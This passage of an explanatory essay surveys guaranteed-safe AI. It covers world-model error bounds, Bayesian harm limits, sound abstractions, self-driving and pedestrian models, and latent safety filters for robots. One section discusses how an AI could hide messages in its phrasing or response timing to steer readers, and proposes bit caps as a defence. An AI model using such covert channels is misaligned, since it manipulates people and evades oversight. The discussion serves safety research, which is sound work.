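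A more serious weakness is that the test examines only slopes in the sample, while the claim concerns slopes the sample may have missed. If the quadrotor's error had a bump of radius 0.1 and height 0.2 somewhere in the sampled region, the error there would exceed the mismatch bound of 0.134, and L would be about 2, nine times the estimate. But with twelve inputs, a ball of that radius fills less than a ten-trillionth of the region. If the bump's position were random, the chance that any of the ten million samples fell inside it would be less than one in a million, so the fitted curve and the p-value would almost certainly be unchanged. We know from the equations Knuth and colleagues wrote down, not from the samples, that the simulated quadrotor has no such bump.

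The confidence level of 0.975 has a similar problem. Knuth and colleagues note that it is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and the theorem does not specify a finite size that is sufficient. If the steepest slopes occur in a tiny part of the region, the batch maxima do not reflect them until the batches are large enough to sample that part regularly.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, rely on a different assumption to estimate L. They point out that every slope between two samples underestimates L, and they reject a common remedy, multiplying the steepest observed slope by a safety factor, as "provably unreliable". Instead, they estimate the distribution of slopes and take the largest slope at which the estimated density is still above a small cutoff. This method assumes that the function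 is as steep somewhere in the region covered by the data as it is anywhere, which we can't check without already knowing something about the function. Their example, 1.5 sin(q), is steepest at zero, so data on both sides of zero satisfy the assumption. Data from between 1 and 2 would never show a slope above 0.81, although the true constant is 1.5.

### How many samples an estimate needs

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove how many samples any method needs in order to estimate L reliably. The details are also in Huang (2023), *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis. The theorem covers functions on a cube with d inputs and sides of length M, whose second derivatives are at most K in size. If a method estimates L to within ε for every such function from n noise-free samples, then for the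 ordinary distance

n ≥ (M·K / (20·ε))^d

Here ε is the error in the estimate of L, not the mismatch bound. With M = 2, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 10, so the method needs at least 10,000 samples for four inputs and a trillion for twelve.

Noise makes the problem harder. With randomly placed samples and normally distributed noise, the number of samples needed to find a point where a function of d inputs is nearly at its steepest grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4), where ε is the error. For four inputs, halving the error takes about 256 times as many samples, compared with 16 times in the noise-free formula. Huang observes that finding the steepest slope is asymptotically as hard as estimating the function's slopes everywhere.

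The same work includes a method that achieves the theorem's rates. It divides the cube into small boxes, fits a flat surface to the data in each and reports the steepest slope. So data can determine L once we know K. But K is another regularity assumption, a limit on how fast the slope can change. If K is 10, a bump that fits in the carriage's gap can be at most 0.006 high, which rules out the burr. A cosine-shaped bump of height 1 would need a K of nearly 2,000, and the measurements cannot exclude that value because they are the same with and without the bump. We could estimate K from data if we had a limit on the third derivatives, but estimating that limit would require one on the fourth, and so on.

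### The same problem in Gaussian-process methods and statistics

Many engineers prefer Gaussian processes, which fit a curve to data and attach an uncertainty to every point. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm that uses them, searches for the best settings of a machine or medical device while trying to avoid every unsafe setting. Researchers have applied it to robots and deep brain stimulation. Its safety proof requires that the true function f stay within β·σ(x) of the fitted curve everywhere, where σ(x) is the uncertainty at x. The factor β includes the kernel norm of f, a number that tends to be larger for functions that vary more or faster.

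Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, searched the mathematical literature for a way to derive an upper limit on this norm from realistic engineering knowledge and found none for any non-trivial case. They report that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of uses a rule of thumb for β instead, which invalidates the safety proof. When they ran the algorithm with a norm that was too low in one experiment, it failed in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, though it was supposed to fail in at most 1 per cent. A very high value doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm may then rule out every new setting as too risky, and it is hard to say what counts as high.

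Fiedler and colleagues therefore base safety on a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how steeply the score can change. Suppose a setting is safe if its score is at least 0, a tested setting scored 1.0, the noise is at most 0.1 and L is 2. Every setting within a distance of 0.45 is then safe, because the score cannot fall by more than 0.9 over that distance. They argue that practitioners can relate a limit on steepness to what they already know about their machine, but do not claim that data can establish L. The kernel norm also has an intuitive meaning, but not one that yields a number. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the conclusion that nobody can currently ensure the safety of algorithms that rely on the norm.

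There is some disagreement about whether data can establish an upper limit on a function's norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents an algorithm that estimates such a limit from data, with a safety proof. It also objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is "similarly nontrivial". But any such proof must assume something further about the function, because adding a function that is zero at every sample leaves the data unchanged and can make the norm as large as we like.

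Statisticians reached a similar result in the 1990s, for a problem unrelated to control. They wanted to draw a band around an estimated probability curve so that the band would contain the whole true curve with, say, 95 per cent probability. A band is called honest if, at the given sample size, this holds for every curve that the assumptions allow. Ideally, the band would also be narrow whenever the true curve is smooth.

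Estimates of the curve itself can adapt in this way. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, describe methods whose error shrinks at the best possible rate,

(log n / n)^(s/(2s+1))

for n observations and smoothness s, without knowing s. With a million observations and ignoring constant factors, this is about 0.011 for a curve with s = 2 and 0.061 for a much rougher one with s = 1/2. But a theorem that Mark Low proved in 1997 implies that honest bands cannot adapt like this. As *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016) explains, an honest interval for the curve's height at one point cannot on average be narrower than the roughest allowed curves require. The estimate may really be accurate to 0.011, but the statistician is not entitled to say so.

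The obstacle is again the hidden bump, because some rough curves are so close to smooth ones that no test can tell them apart at the given sample size. Hoffmann and Nickl show that honest adaptive bands become possible if we assume that the true curve is not one of these. They also show that the excluded curves have a vanishingly small probability under some natural priors, so the assumption is mild for anyone who accepts such a prior. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) discusses an alternative assumption, that the curve is about as rough at small scales as at large ones. A smooth rail with one burr violates this assumption, but where it holds, we can use data about the visible scales to learn about the invisible ones.

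Hoffmann and Nickl also construct a band that appears to avoid the limitation in Low's theorem. For each fixed curve, the band reaches its stated coverage given enough observations, but how many are enough depends on the unknown curve. They warn that nobody can rely on such a band at a fixed sample size. The same warning applies to confidence levels that hold only in the limit of infinitely large batches.

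### Contacts, thresholds and crowds

Many real systems do not have a small Lipschitz constant. If a robot finger presses on a table with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the force rises from zero to 100 newtons within a millimetre. Chakrabarty and colleagues name friction and contact as typical reasons accurate models are hard to obtain. A circuit breaker that trips at 100 amperes has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps. The same is true of a stock exchange that halts trading when an index has fallen by a set percentage.

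Engineers can model a jump if they know where it is. They write one smooth rule for the finger before it touches the table, another for afterwards, and a condition for switching between them. The regularity premise is then that each rule is smooth and the list of switches is complete. Samples cannot confirm that the list is complete, because a missing switch could lie between them, just as a bump can.

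Steepness is harder to bound when the model includes people. It is a ratio of distances, but there is no obvious distance between two pieces of text. Two instructions that differ only by the word "not" are close by most measures and can have opposite effects. Averaging over many people sometimes restores smoothness if they decide independently. If a million people each decide by a coin toss, the share who choose yes has a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points. When people influence one another, a small change in one person can still change the total sharply. In a 1978 example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs no others, the next needs one, and so on up to 99, so all 100 eventually riot. If the person who needed one other needs two instead, only the first person riots.

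A tiny change in one person's character has changed the outcome by 99 people. A regularity assumption for a world model that includes crowds or markets would have to limit how strongly people influence one another, including in ways that nobody has modelled.

### A prior over world models

Bayesian methods do not need a fixed limit on steepness. They start with a list of possible theories of the world, give each a prior weight, and increase the weight of the theories that predict the data well, which produces updated weights called the posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a posterior to put an upper limit on the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. The approach assumes that one of the theories is true, though we don't know which. If the true theory is among the credible ones, and we act only when even the most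 pessimistic of these predicts that the action is safe, then the true theory must predict that it is safe too.

The method ranks the theories by posterior weight and treats a theory as credible if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the probability of harm under each is 0.001, 0.02 and 0.6. With α = 0.05, the third theory is excluded and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.02. With α = 0.005, all three remain and the limit is 0.6.

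The theorem states that if

α < δ · (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability among the theories that remain. This holds at all times and for all actions, even if the observations depend on one another. The proof relies on the fact that data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, so it always stays on the list.

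The premise is that the true theory is on the list and that we know a lower limit on its prior weight. In the example with α = 0.005 and δ = 0.1, that weight must be above 0.05. Realistic weights would be far smaller. If a prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For δ = 0.01, α must then be below about 10⁻³⁰³, and the list would include a huge number of far-fetched theories.

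Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which the true theory was on the list by design. An agent chooses among ten actions, and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, all with equal prior weight, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At larger values of α, the limit on harm was valid much more often than the theorem guarantees, but it usually underestimated the harm from actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50 per cent.

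This premise is no easier to test than smoothness. A theory in which the rail is smooth and one in which it has a burr at 0.5 make the same predictions everywhere outside the gap, so data from outside the gap never change their relative weights. If the smooth theory starts with 99 times the weight of the other, the ratio is still 99 after a million such measurements. Bengio and colleagues describe a more worrying pair of theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when an instrument records it. As long as the instrument works, no observation favours the first over the second. Data can show that every theory on the list predicts badly, but not that the list includes the true one. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth, and those theories could still be wrong about a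 rare harm.

The Bayesian premise is easier to satisfy, however. A Lipschitz constant of 19 excludes the burr, whereas a prior can give the burr a small weight and let the safeguard block actions that would be dangerous if it existed. If the list of theories is long enough, it is quite plausible that the true one has positive weight. But the guarantee needs a number for that weight, and a long list makes the calculation harder and the safeguard more restrictive. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution and computation among their open problems. They also hope that future bounds could use partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

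A later proposal avoids the premise about the truth by making a weaker claim. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe Scientist AI, a system that learns to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language. A predictor is dangerous, by their definition, if its use causes more than a set level of harm even when a safeguard checks its answers. They prove that

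probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

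The theorem measures harm by the exact posterior, not by what happens in the world, so its guarantee is model-relative, with the posterior as the model. Whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". The argument also requires that nobody designed the prior or selected the data to steer the system toward harmful results. An honest predictor that has never seen evidence of the burr would report a low probability that it exists, and the carriage could still get stuck.

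### Why physics makes some premises more credible

Someone could object that this standard is impossible to meet. All induction goes beyond the data, and no finite number of sunrises proves there will be another. If the bump argument discredits guarantees about AI, it seems to discredit guarantees about bridges and aircraft as well.

The objection is right that proof is the wrong standard for a regularity premise. But some of these premises are much better supported than others, and the best support comes from outside the data set. For a pendulum one metre long, the laws of mechanics give an angular acceleration of −9.81 sin(θ), where θ is the angle. The slope of this function never exceeds 9.81 in magnitude, even at angles that nobody has measured. An engineer can add 9.81 to a limit on the learned model's steepness, which is computable from the network's weights, to get an upper limit on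 the Lipschitz constant of f − g.

This limit relies on laws that physicists have tested on many other objects. It also assumes that the rod is rigid and that nothing obstructs the pendulum, which an engineer can check by looking. Similarly, someone worried about burrs can run a finger along the rail. A burr also needs a physical cause, and we can judge which causes are likely from how the rail was made.

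Nobody has a comparable law for crowds or markets. Partial substitutes exist, such as an exchange's written rules for when trading stops, but they cover only a few of the ways people can react abruptly. In Granovetter's crowd, an observer who knew exactly how 99 of the 100 people would behave might still not know whether one person or all 100 would riot.

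## Making the world model deliberately loose

If nobody can confirm that a model is accurate to within a small ε, an alternative is to use a looser model. A sound over-approximation allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so a safety proof about it also covers the real system. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI give this as their main answer to mismatch between the model and the real system. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a claim such as "the temperature will be less than 50" can be accurate without being exact, and that a sound guarantee needs accuracy first.

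### A model with two states

Suppose an engineer reads the temperature x of a machine once a minute. The next reading is always between 0.9x and 0.9x + 4, depending on the workload. Predicting it exactly would require forecasting the workload, but a cruder model can avoid this by using only two states, "below 50" and "50 or above". If x is below 50, the next reading is below 0.9 × 50 + 4 = 49, so the model allows only "below 50" to follow "below 50". It allows either state to follow "50 or above". This proves that a machine that starts below 50 always stays below 50, whatever its workload. The model is too crude to prove that the temperature stays below 45, even for a machine that starts at 30 and so never gets above 40.

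Dalrymple and colleagues call a model of this kind a sound abstraction and define it by the condition

f # a ⪯ a # g

Here f gives the probabilities of the real system's next state, a lists the descriptions that fit a real state, and g gives the model's prediction for the next description. The symbol # means "followed by". On the left, the real system takes a step and we describe the result. On the right, we describe the system first and let the model take the step. The condition requires that everything the left side can produce is also allowed by the right side. From a reading of 48, both sides give "below 50". From 52, the next reading is between 46.8 and 50.8, and the model allows both descriptions. (In the paper's formula, g returns a single probability distribution for each description. The example lets it return a set, as the paper's general definition of a world model permits.)

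If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number. For two steps,

f # f # a ⪯ f # a # g ⪯ a # g # g

A sound model therefore stays sound over any horizon, although the set of outcomes it allows may grow until it is useless.

The condition contains f, the true dynamics, so nobody can check it by studying the model alone. Suppose the descriptions are the real states, and the model allows every next state within ε of its prediction. The condition then holds exactly when the mismatch is at most ε everywhere. A loose model therefore needs the same kind of premise as a neural ODE with a mismatch bound, but its premise is weaker and often easier to support. For the machine, the engineer has to know how fast it cools and how much heat it can gain in a minute, which its power supply limits. If the fan fails, the premise about cooling is false and the temperature may pass 50.

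### Possibilities without probabilities

A model can be vague by assigning probabilities to possibilities, or by listing them without probabilities, which is called nondeterminism. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian steps out and the brakes fail, and the brakes fail once in 1,000 times, whatever the pedestrian does. If the pedestrian steps out exactly 10 per cent of the time, the probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000. A nondeterministic model of the pedestrian lists only "steps out" and "waits". A proof has to cover both, so the best upper limit it can give for the probability of a collision is 1 in 1,000.

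Imprecise probability lies between the two. It uses a set of probability distributions, and the proof has to hold for all of them. If the probability that someone steps out is between 5 and 20 per cent, the probability of a collision is at most 1 in 5,000. A verifier can use rough knowledge about frequencies without treating it as exact. The proof still depends on how the risks are related. If the brakes might fail more often when someone steps out, the limit of 1 in 5,000 no longer follows.

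*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the British programme, argues against treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, because some sets of possibilities come with no probabilities, nor even a natural definition of "equally likely". Suppose we know only that someone walks at between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. If all speeds in that range are equally likely, the probability of a speed above 1.25 metres per second is 50 per cent. The same person takes between 5 and 20 seconds to walk 10 metres, and a speed above 1.25 metres per second means taking less than 8 seconds. If all those times are equally likely, the probability is 20 per cent. We have no reason to prefer either answer.

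Introducing a system can also change the probabilities of events around it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as the drivers get used to them. Pedestrians who learn that such cars always stop might also step out more often. A probability measured before the cars arrived would then be too low, but a limit on how fast people can walk would still hold.

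Nondeterminism gives the verifier more work, because the specification has to hold for every combination of behaviours. Ten people with three possible behaviours each have 59,049 combinations. If they can all choose again at each of five steps, there are about 7 × 10²³. Verifiers avoid listing them by computing with sets, which can make the result looser still.

### The ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples of a rated chatbot, an epidemic model and a sorting program are not from their paper.

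| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A chatbot trained on people's ratings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural ODE with no mismatch bound |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes human-made models seriously enough | Bengio's "cautious scientist" |
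| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | An epidemic model in which experts have checked every link |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that a program sorts any list correctly |

Accuracy is not the main difference between Level 1 and the higher levels. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review citing 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Experts can challenge each assumption in an audited Level 3 model, but the model may still be unsound. For example, they can approve every link in an epidemic model without noticing that one is missing.

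A neural ODE with a mismatch bound has the form of a Level 4 model, a prediction with an error margin meant to cover the true dynamics, but Level 4 also requires a proof from physical laws. The pendulum model comes close to meeting that requirement, because mechanics limits how steep the pendulum's true dynamics can be. A robot arm model whose bound comes from samples is still Level 1, although its engineers have at least stated how wrong it may be.

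Dalrymple and colleagues apply the label "guaranteed safe" to whole research agendas, so the cut-off on this scale is not sharp. Level 0 cannot qualify, because their definition requires a world model. Level 2 can qualify, since Bengio's agenda is one of their central examples and Dalrymple aims for Levels 2 to 4 in the British programme. A guarantee at Level 2 depends on a prior over theories, so it does not require a sound over-approximation. A Level 1 simulator fits the definition poorly, because they want people to be able to interpret and audit the model. Level 5 also has no world model, but it is at the top because its guarantee would hold in any world. This is equivalent to using the loosest possible model, one that allows everything. Such a model is always sound, but it supports very few proofs about harm to people.

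Level 4 is the most ambitious way to establish soundness. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's physics is accurate enough to do this in known domains, and that the specification should forbid the system from leaving those domains. They expect the computations to be immense and suggest building models in layers, the way scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They also allow one system to mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and weaker ones of society. A proof that relies on both kinds of model is only as secure as the weaker one.

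### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a self-driving car's world model describes a pedestrian only as "moves at up to 2 metres per second". After five seconds the pedestrian may be anywhere within 10 metres, a circle of 314 square metres. If the car has to prove that it will not touch anyone in that time, it must stay out of the whole circle.

The car can plan over a shorter time, but this may not help. Let the pedestrian stand 2 metres to the side of the car's path. The car is 4.5 metres long and slows by 5 metres per second every second when it brakes, so from a speed of v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. There is a last point from which it can still stop before it reaches the pedestrian. If it drives on from there at a steady speed, it needs

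v/10 + 4.5/v seconds

to get past. This is shortest at about 6.7 metres per second (24 kilometres per hour), where it takes 1.34 seconds. But the pedestrian could be in the way after one second, so the car cannot prove at any steady speed that it will pass safely. It has to stop, and because starting from rest is slower still, it has to wait for as long as the pedestrian stands there. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Even stopping is provably safe only if the specification ignores contact with a stationary car, since the pedestrian could walk into it.

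We can restrict the car less by assuming more about the pedestrian. If a pedestrian who is standing still needs a full second to reach 2 metres per second, they need at least 1.5 seconds to reach the car's path. We can then prove that the car is safe to pass at 6.7 metres per second. The table compares this assumption with others.

| Assumption about the standing pedestrian | Earliest time in the car's path | Can the car prove it will pass safely? | Who makes the assumption false? |
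|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at up to 12.5 m/s, slightly faster than any recorded sprint | 0.16 s | No | Nobody on foot |
| Moves at up to 2 m/s | 1 s | No | Anyone who runs |
| Moves at up to 2 m/s and needs a second to reach that speed | 1.5 s | Yes | Anyone who runs or starts quickly |
| Will wait, according to a neural network | Never | Yes | Anyone the network misjudges |

The limit of 2 metres per second is too loose to let the car pass, and some pedestrians still exceed it. A runner at 4 metres per second covers 20 metres in five seconds, which is far outside the circle that the proof relied on. A limit that holds for everyone on foot gives the circle a radius of 62.5 metres. The neural network might predict most pedestrians better than any of the simple limits, but nobody can verify that by reading its weights. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this conflict between accuracy and interpretability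 to be general. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable, since an accurate one would itself be a generally intelligent AI system. They recommend nondeterminism because people can still read and audit a list of possible behaviours.

Assigning probabilities to what pedestrians do would also let the car move. A specification could accept the risk if at most one standing pedestrian in a million stepped out in front of a passing car. At that rate, with 10,000 cars that each pass 1,000 pedestrians a day, someone would still step out about ten times a day, so the brakes would have to prevent nearly all the collisions. The designers would also need evidence that the one-in-a-million figure holds, including on streets and in crowds unlike those where they measured it.

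Dalrymple and colleagues propose two specifications for self-driving cars. The car would meet a full set of rules in the scenarios its world model covers. Elsewhere, it would meet a smaller set of core safety rules, using a backup system whose world model assumes less about the surroundings. The loosest model would then be used only where stopping is acceptable. This would not help a car make progress in a crowded street if only the loose assumptions hold there.

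### The dispute over usefulness

Ammann's example of a simplified model that works is a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind. Its designers trained it entirely in a simulator fitted to data. The hardest part to model was contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, so they used an abstraction with three extra springs. Ammann reports that this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. He acknowledges that the abstraction has no certified error bound, and suggests that a monitor could switch to a backup controller if the ball behaved differently from the model.

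The robot is good evidence that a simplified model can be useful, but it doesn't show that a sound model can be. The springs approximate the rubber, with no guarantee that they cover everything the rubber can do. To make the model sound, engineers would have to add a margin that covers every speed, spin and angle of the ball and every state of wear of the rubber, then check whether the robot could still prove that its shots land on the table. The lack of a guarantee hardly matters in a game, where a bad prediction only loses a point.

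Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, doubts that useful sound models of such systems can be built. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see time spent on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. In a comment under Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative, and asks for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also accuses advocates of citing closed, well-understood domains to argue that the work is feasible, then citing the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important.

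This goes too far as a claim about all systems, because the two-state model of the machine is both sound and informative. It is more convincing for systems like the rubber on the bat, for which the essay offers no sound model. Ammann replies to the general worry that any approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so people can examine them. That is an advantage, but stating an assumption does not make it true, and the burden of proof that Hatfield-Dodds describes remains.

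Part of the disagreement is about how loose a model may be. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that make DNA and provably cannot make anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require proving that each sequence is harmless to humans, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In another comment under the essay, Omohundro replied that they meant a list of safe sequences, approved by a biosafety board, for example. The proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

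A list of approved sequences treats every other sequence as dangerous, which is about as loose as a model of biology can be. The machine only has to check whether a sequence is on the list, which involves no biology. The biological assumption is that the board was right about every sequence it approved. The drawback is that researchers cannot make a new sequence until the board has approved it.

Ammann's check on whether a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell is less strict, though Ammann admits that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Ammann suggests developing an antibody against each risky protein and refusing to make a protein only if no antibody can be found. This would allow more useful research, but the safety claim would then depend on whether the antibodies work and reach patients in time.

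### People who read messages

A sound model of a pedestrian exists because human bodies have a top speed, even if the model is too loose to let the car move. No comparable limit applies to what a person may do after reading a message. A few words can lead a reader to hand over a password, stop taking a medicine or attack someone. The only model known to be sound for every reader and message is that the reader may do anything a person can do. Under that model, an AI system cannot prove any message safe, so it cannot send any, just as the car cannot move. A tighter assumption, such as that nobody reacts violently to a polite answer, would let the system write, but it is probably false for some reader.

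A commenter under Ammann's essay asks how to construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another commenter suggests assuming that a person is safe from manipulation by fewer than N bits of information. This builds on the essay's idea that if a problem has exactly one correct solution, and the answer comes with a proof of this, the AI system can only give that answer or decline. It has one bit of choice, so it cannot hide a message in the way it phrases its solution. If there are 1,000 acceptable solutions, the choice among them can carry about 10 bits.

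Capping the number of bits an AI system can send someone limits how precisely it can steer them. With 20 one-bit answers, it can choose among about a million sequences, far fewer than the number of possible emails. But the count has to include everything the person can observe. If the system can also delay each answer by one of eight recognisable intervals, every answer carries three more bits. The commenter who proposes the limit raises this timing problem and admits that nobody knows a good value for the limit, N.

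The number of bits also doesn't measure the size of the harm. A single "yes" can be disastrous if the question was whether to launch a missile. Proving the answer correct would rule out some such cases, but only for questions with a formal definition of correctness, and most questions people ask a chatbot have none.

The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. The essay also describes the approach as less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individuals, unless the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable.

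An electrical grid, which the essay considers a better application, also includes people, but a model of it can use both physical limits and averages. Suppose a million homes each have a main fuse that limits them to 20 kilowatts, and their combined demand normally peaks at 2 gigawatts. The fuses provide a sound limit of 20 gigawatts, whatever the residents do, but an operator who prepared for it would need ten times the usual capacity. A limit of 3 gigawatts would be far more useful, and reasonable as long as households decided mostly independently. If an AI system managed the grid by sending every household the same price signal, it could prompt them all to charge their cars at once. The operator would then have to prove that the system never sends such a signal, or include the signal's effect on people in the model.

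Loose models of people work much better in computer security. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 revision of the plan for the British programme, made cybersecurity the initial focus of its applications and kept the aim of modelling uncertainty both with and without probabilities. A verifier can assume that an attacker may send a program any input, without predicting which, and prove that the program never reveals a password. The proof covers every attacker who can reach the program only through its inputs, because the specification is about what the program does, not how a person reacts to it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

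## What has been shown with large learned world models

The learned models that roboticists and meteorologists already use fall between a neural ODE with a few variables and a model of society. Some have hundreds of millions of state variables, and researchers have compared many of these models with reality. The comparisons show which difficulties with small models persist in larger ones and which become milder.

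### How a latent world model works

Two colour images of 256 by 256 pixels contain 393,216 numbers, most of which matter little for what a robot should do next. A latent world model compresses them. One network, the encoder, turns the images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A second network, the predictor, takes z and the robot's action a and estimates the latent state one step later:

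ẑ = predictor(z, a)

When the next images arrive, the encoder uses them, and often the estimate too, to produce a new latent state. To predict several steps ahead without new images, the program feeds each prediction back into the predictor. Researchers call this a rollout.

The numbers in a latent state z have no assigned meaning, unlike the position of a weight on a spring, which an engineer can check with a ruler. Nobody can write "no sweets have spilled" as a formula in z. The safety specification is therefore usually a third network, trained on images that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

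### Safety filters in a latent space

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used a large learned world model to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. Nobody has good equations for how a soft bag of loose sweets moves. The researchers recorded 1,300 attempts, 1,000 of them with random movements, and labelled the images that showed a spill. The model's latent state had 98,304 numbers, 384 for each of 256 image patches.

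Their filter looks for states from which the robot can no longer prevent a spill. The specification network gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if sweets have spilled. The value V(z) is the lowest margin that will ever occur if the robot does its best from now on, so

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), the highest V(ẑ) that any action can achieve )

If a proposed action would bring V below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the action that keeps V highest. V gives earlier warning than ℓ alone. In a simulation where a robot knocked over two blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while ℓ turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

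Nobody can solve this equation exactly for so many variables, so another network learns an approximate V from rollouts. Nakamura and colleagues checked the method on a simulated car with three true state variables, for which they could compute the exact answer. The latent state had 544 numbers, and they stopped each rollout after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep it from drifting too far from the data. The filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of states as safe. It kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting points where safety was possible.

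On the real arm, a controller trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in four, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder, which was pretrained on a large collection of other images, gave similar latent states to similar-looking bags, while the predictor had learned the motion of only one kind of bag.

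None of this is a guarantee, even about the latent model. An exact V would give an assurance relative to the specification and the data used to train the world model, but the V in use is approximate. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances" because the errors of all the networks can combine.

A latent model can also be badly wrong about hazards missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one without any recordings of a car entering a forbidden region. When a rollout entered the region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. To address this, they trained several predictors and treated an action as unsafe if their predictions differed strongly. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the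 failure rate was 41 per cent without a filter, 30 per cent with the earlier filter and 20 per cent with the new one. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 per cent.

This filter has a statistical guarantee only against false alarms. Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold so that situations like those in the training data rarely exceed it. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar situations stay below the threshold, or how wrong the predictions can be when the predictors agree.

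### The newest attempt at an error bound

Predictors trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery area and moves 1.5 times as fast as it ever did in training. The predictors continued to agree, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly, as the distance between each predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces when the next image arrives. It then uses recent errors to set a radius for how wrong the next prediction could be, and takes the lowest V within that radius.

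A 480-run experiment compared a new safety filter with three older ones on a robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the filters received delayed images, the new one prevented twice as many failures as the best of the older ones.

Cao and Bansal's paper, from September 2026, also contains the newest attempt to prove a limit on a latent model's error. With the settings they used on the real arm, the theorem gives a probability of at least 75 per cent that, in a run of T steps, the error exceeds the radius in at most a share

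0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T

of the steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, this is 56 per cent. The theorem therefore allows the error to exceed the radius more than half the time, including at the moment when the tomato leaves the dustpan. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

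None of these filters has a mismatch bound, and the theorem is far weaker than one. For systems with thousands of variables, the closest result is the statistical guarantee that Huang and colleagues sought for 8,192 variables, but their method has no learned dynamics model and therefore no mismatch to bound.

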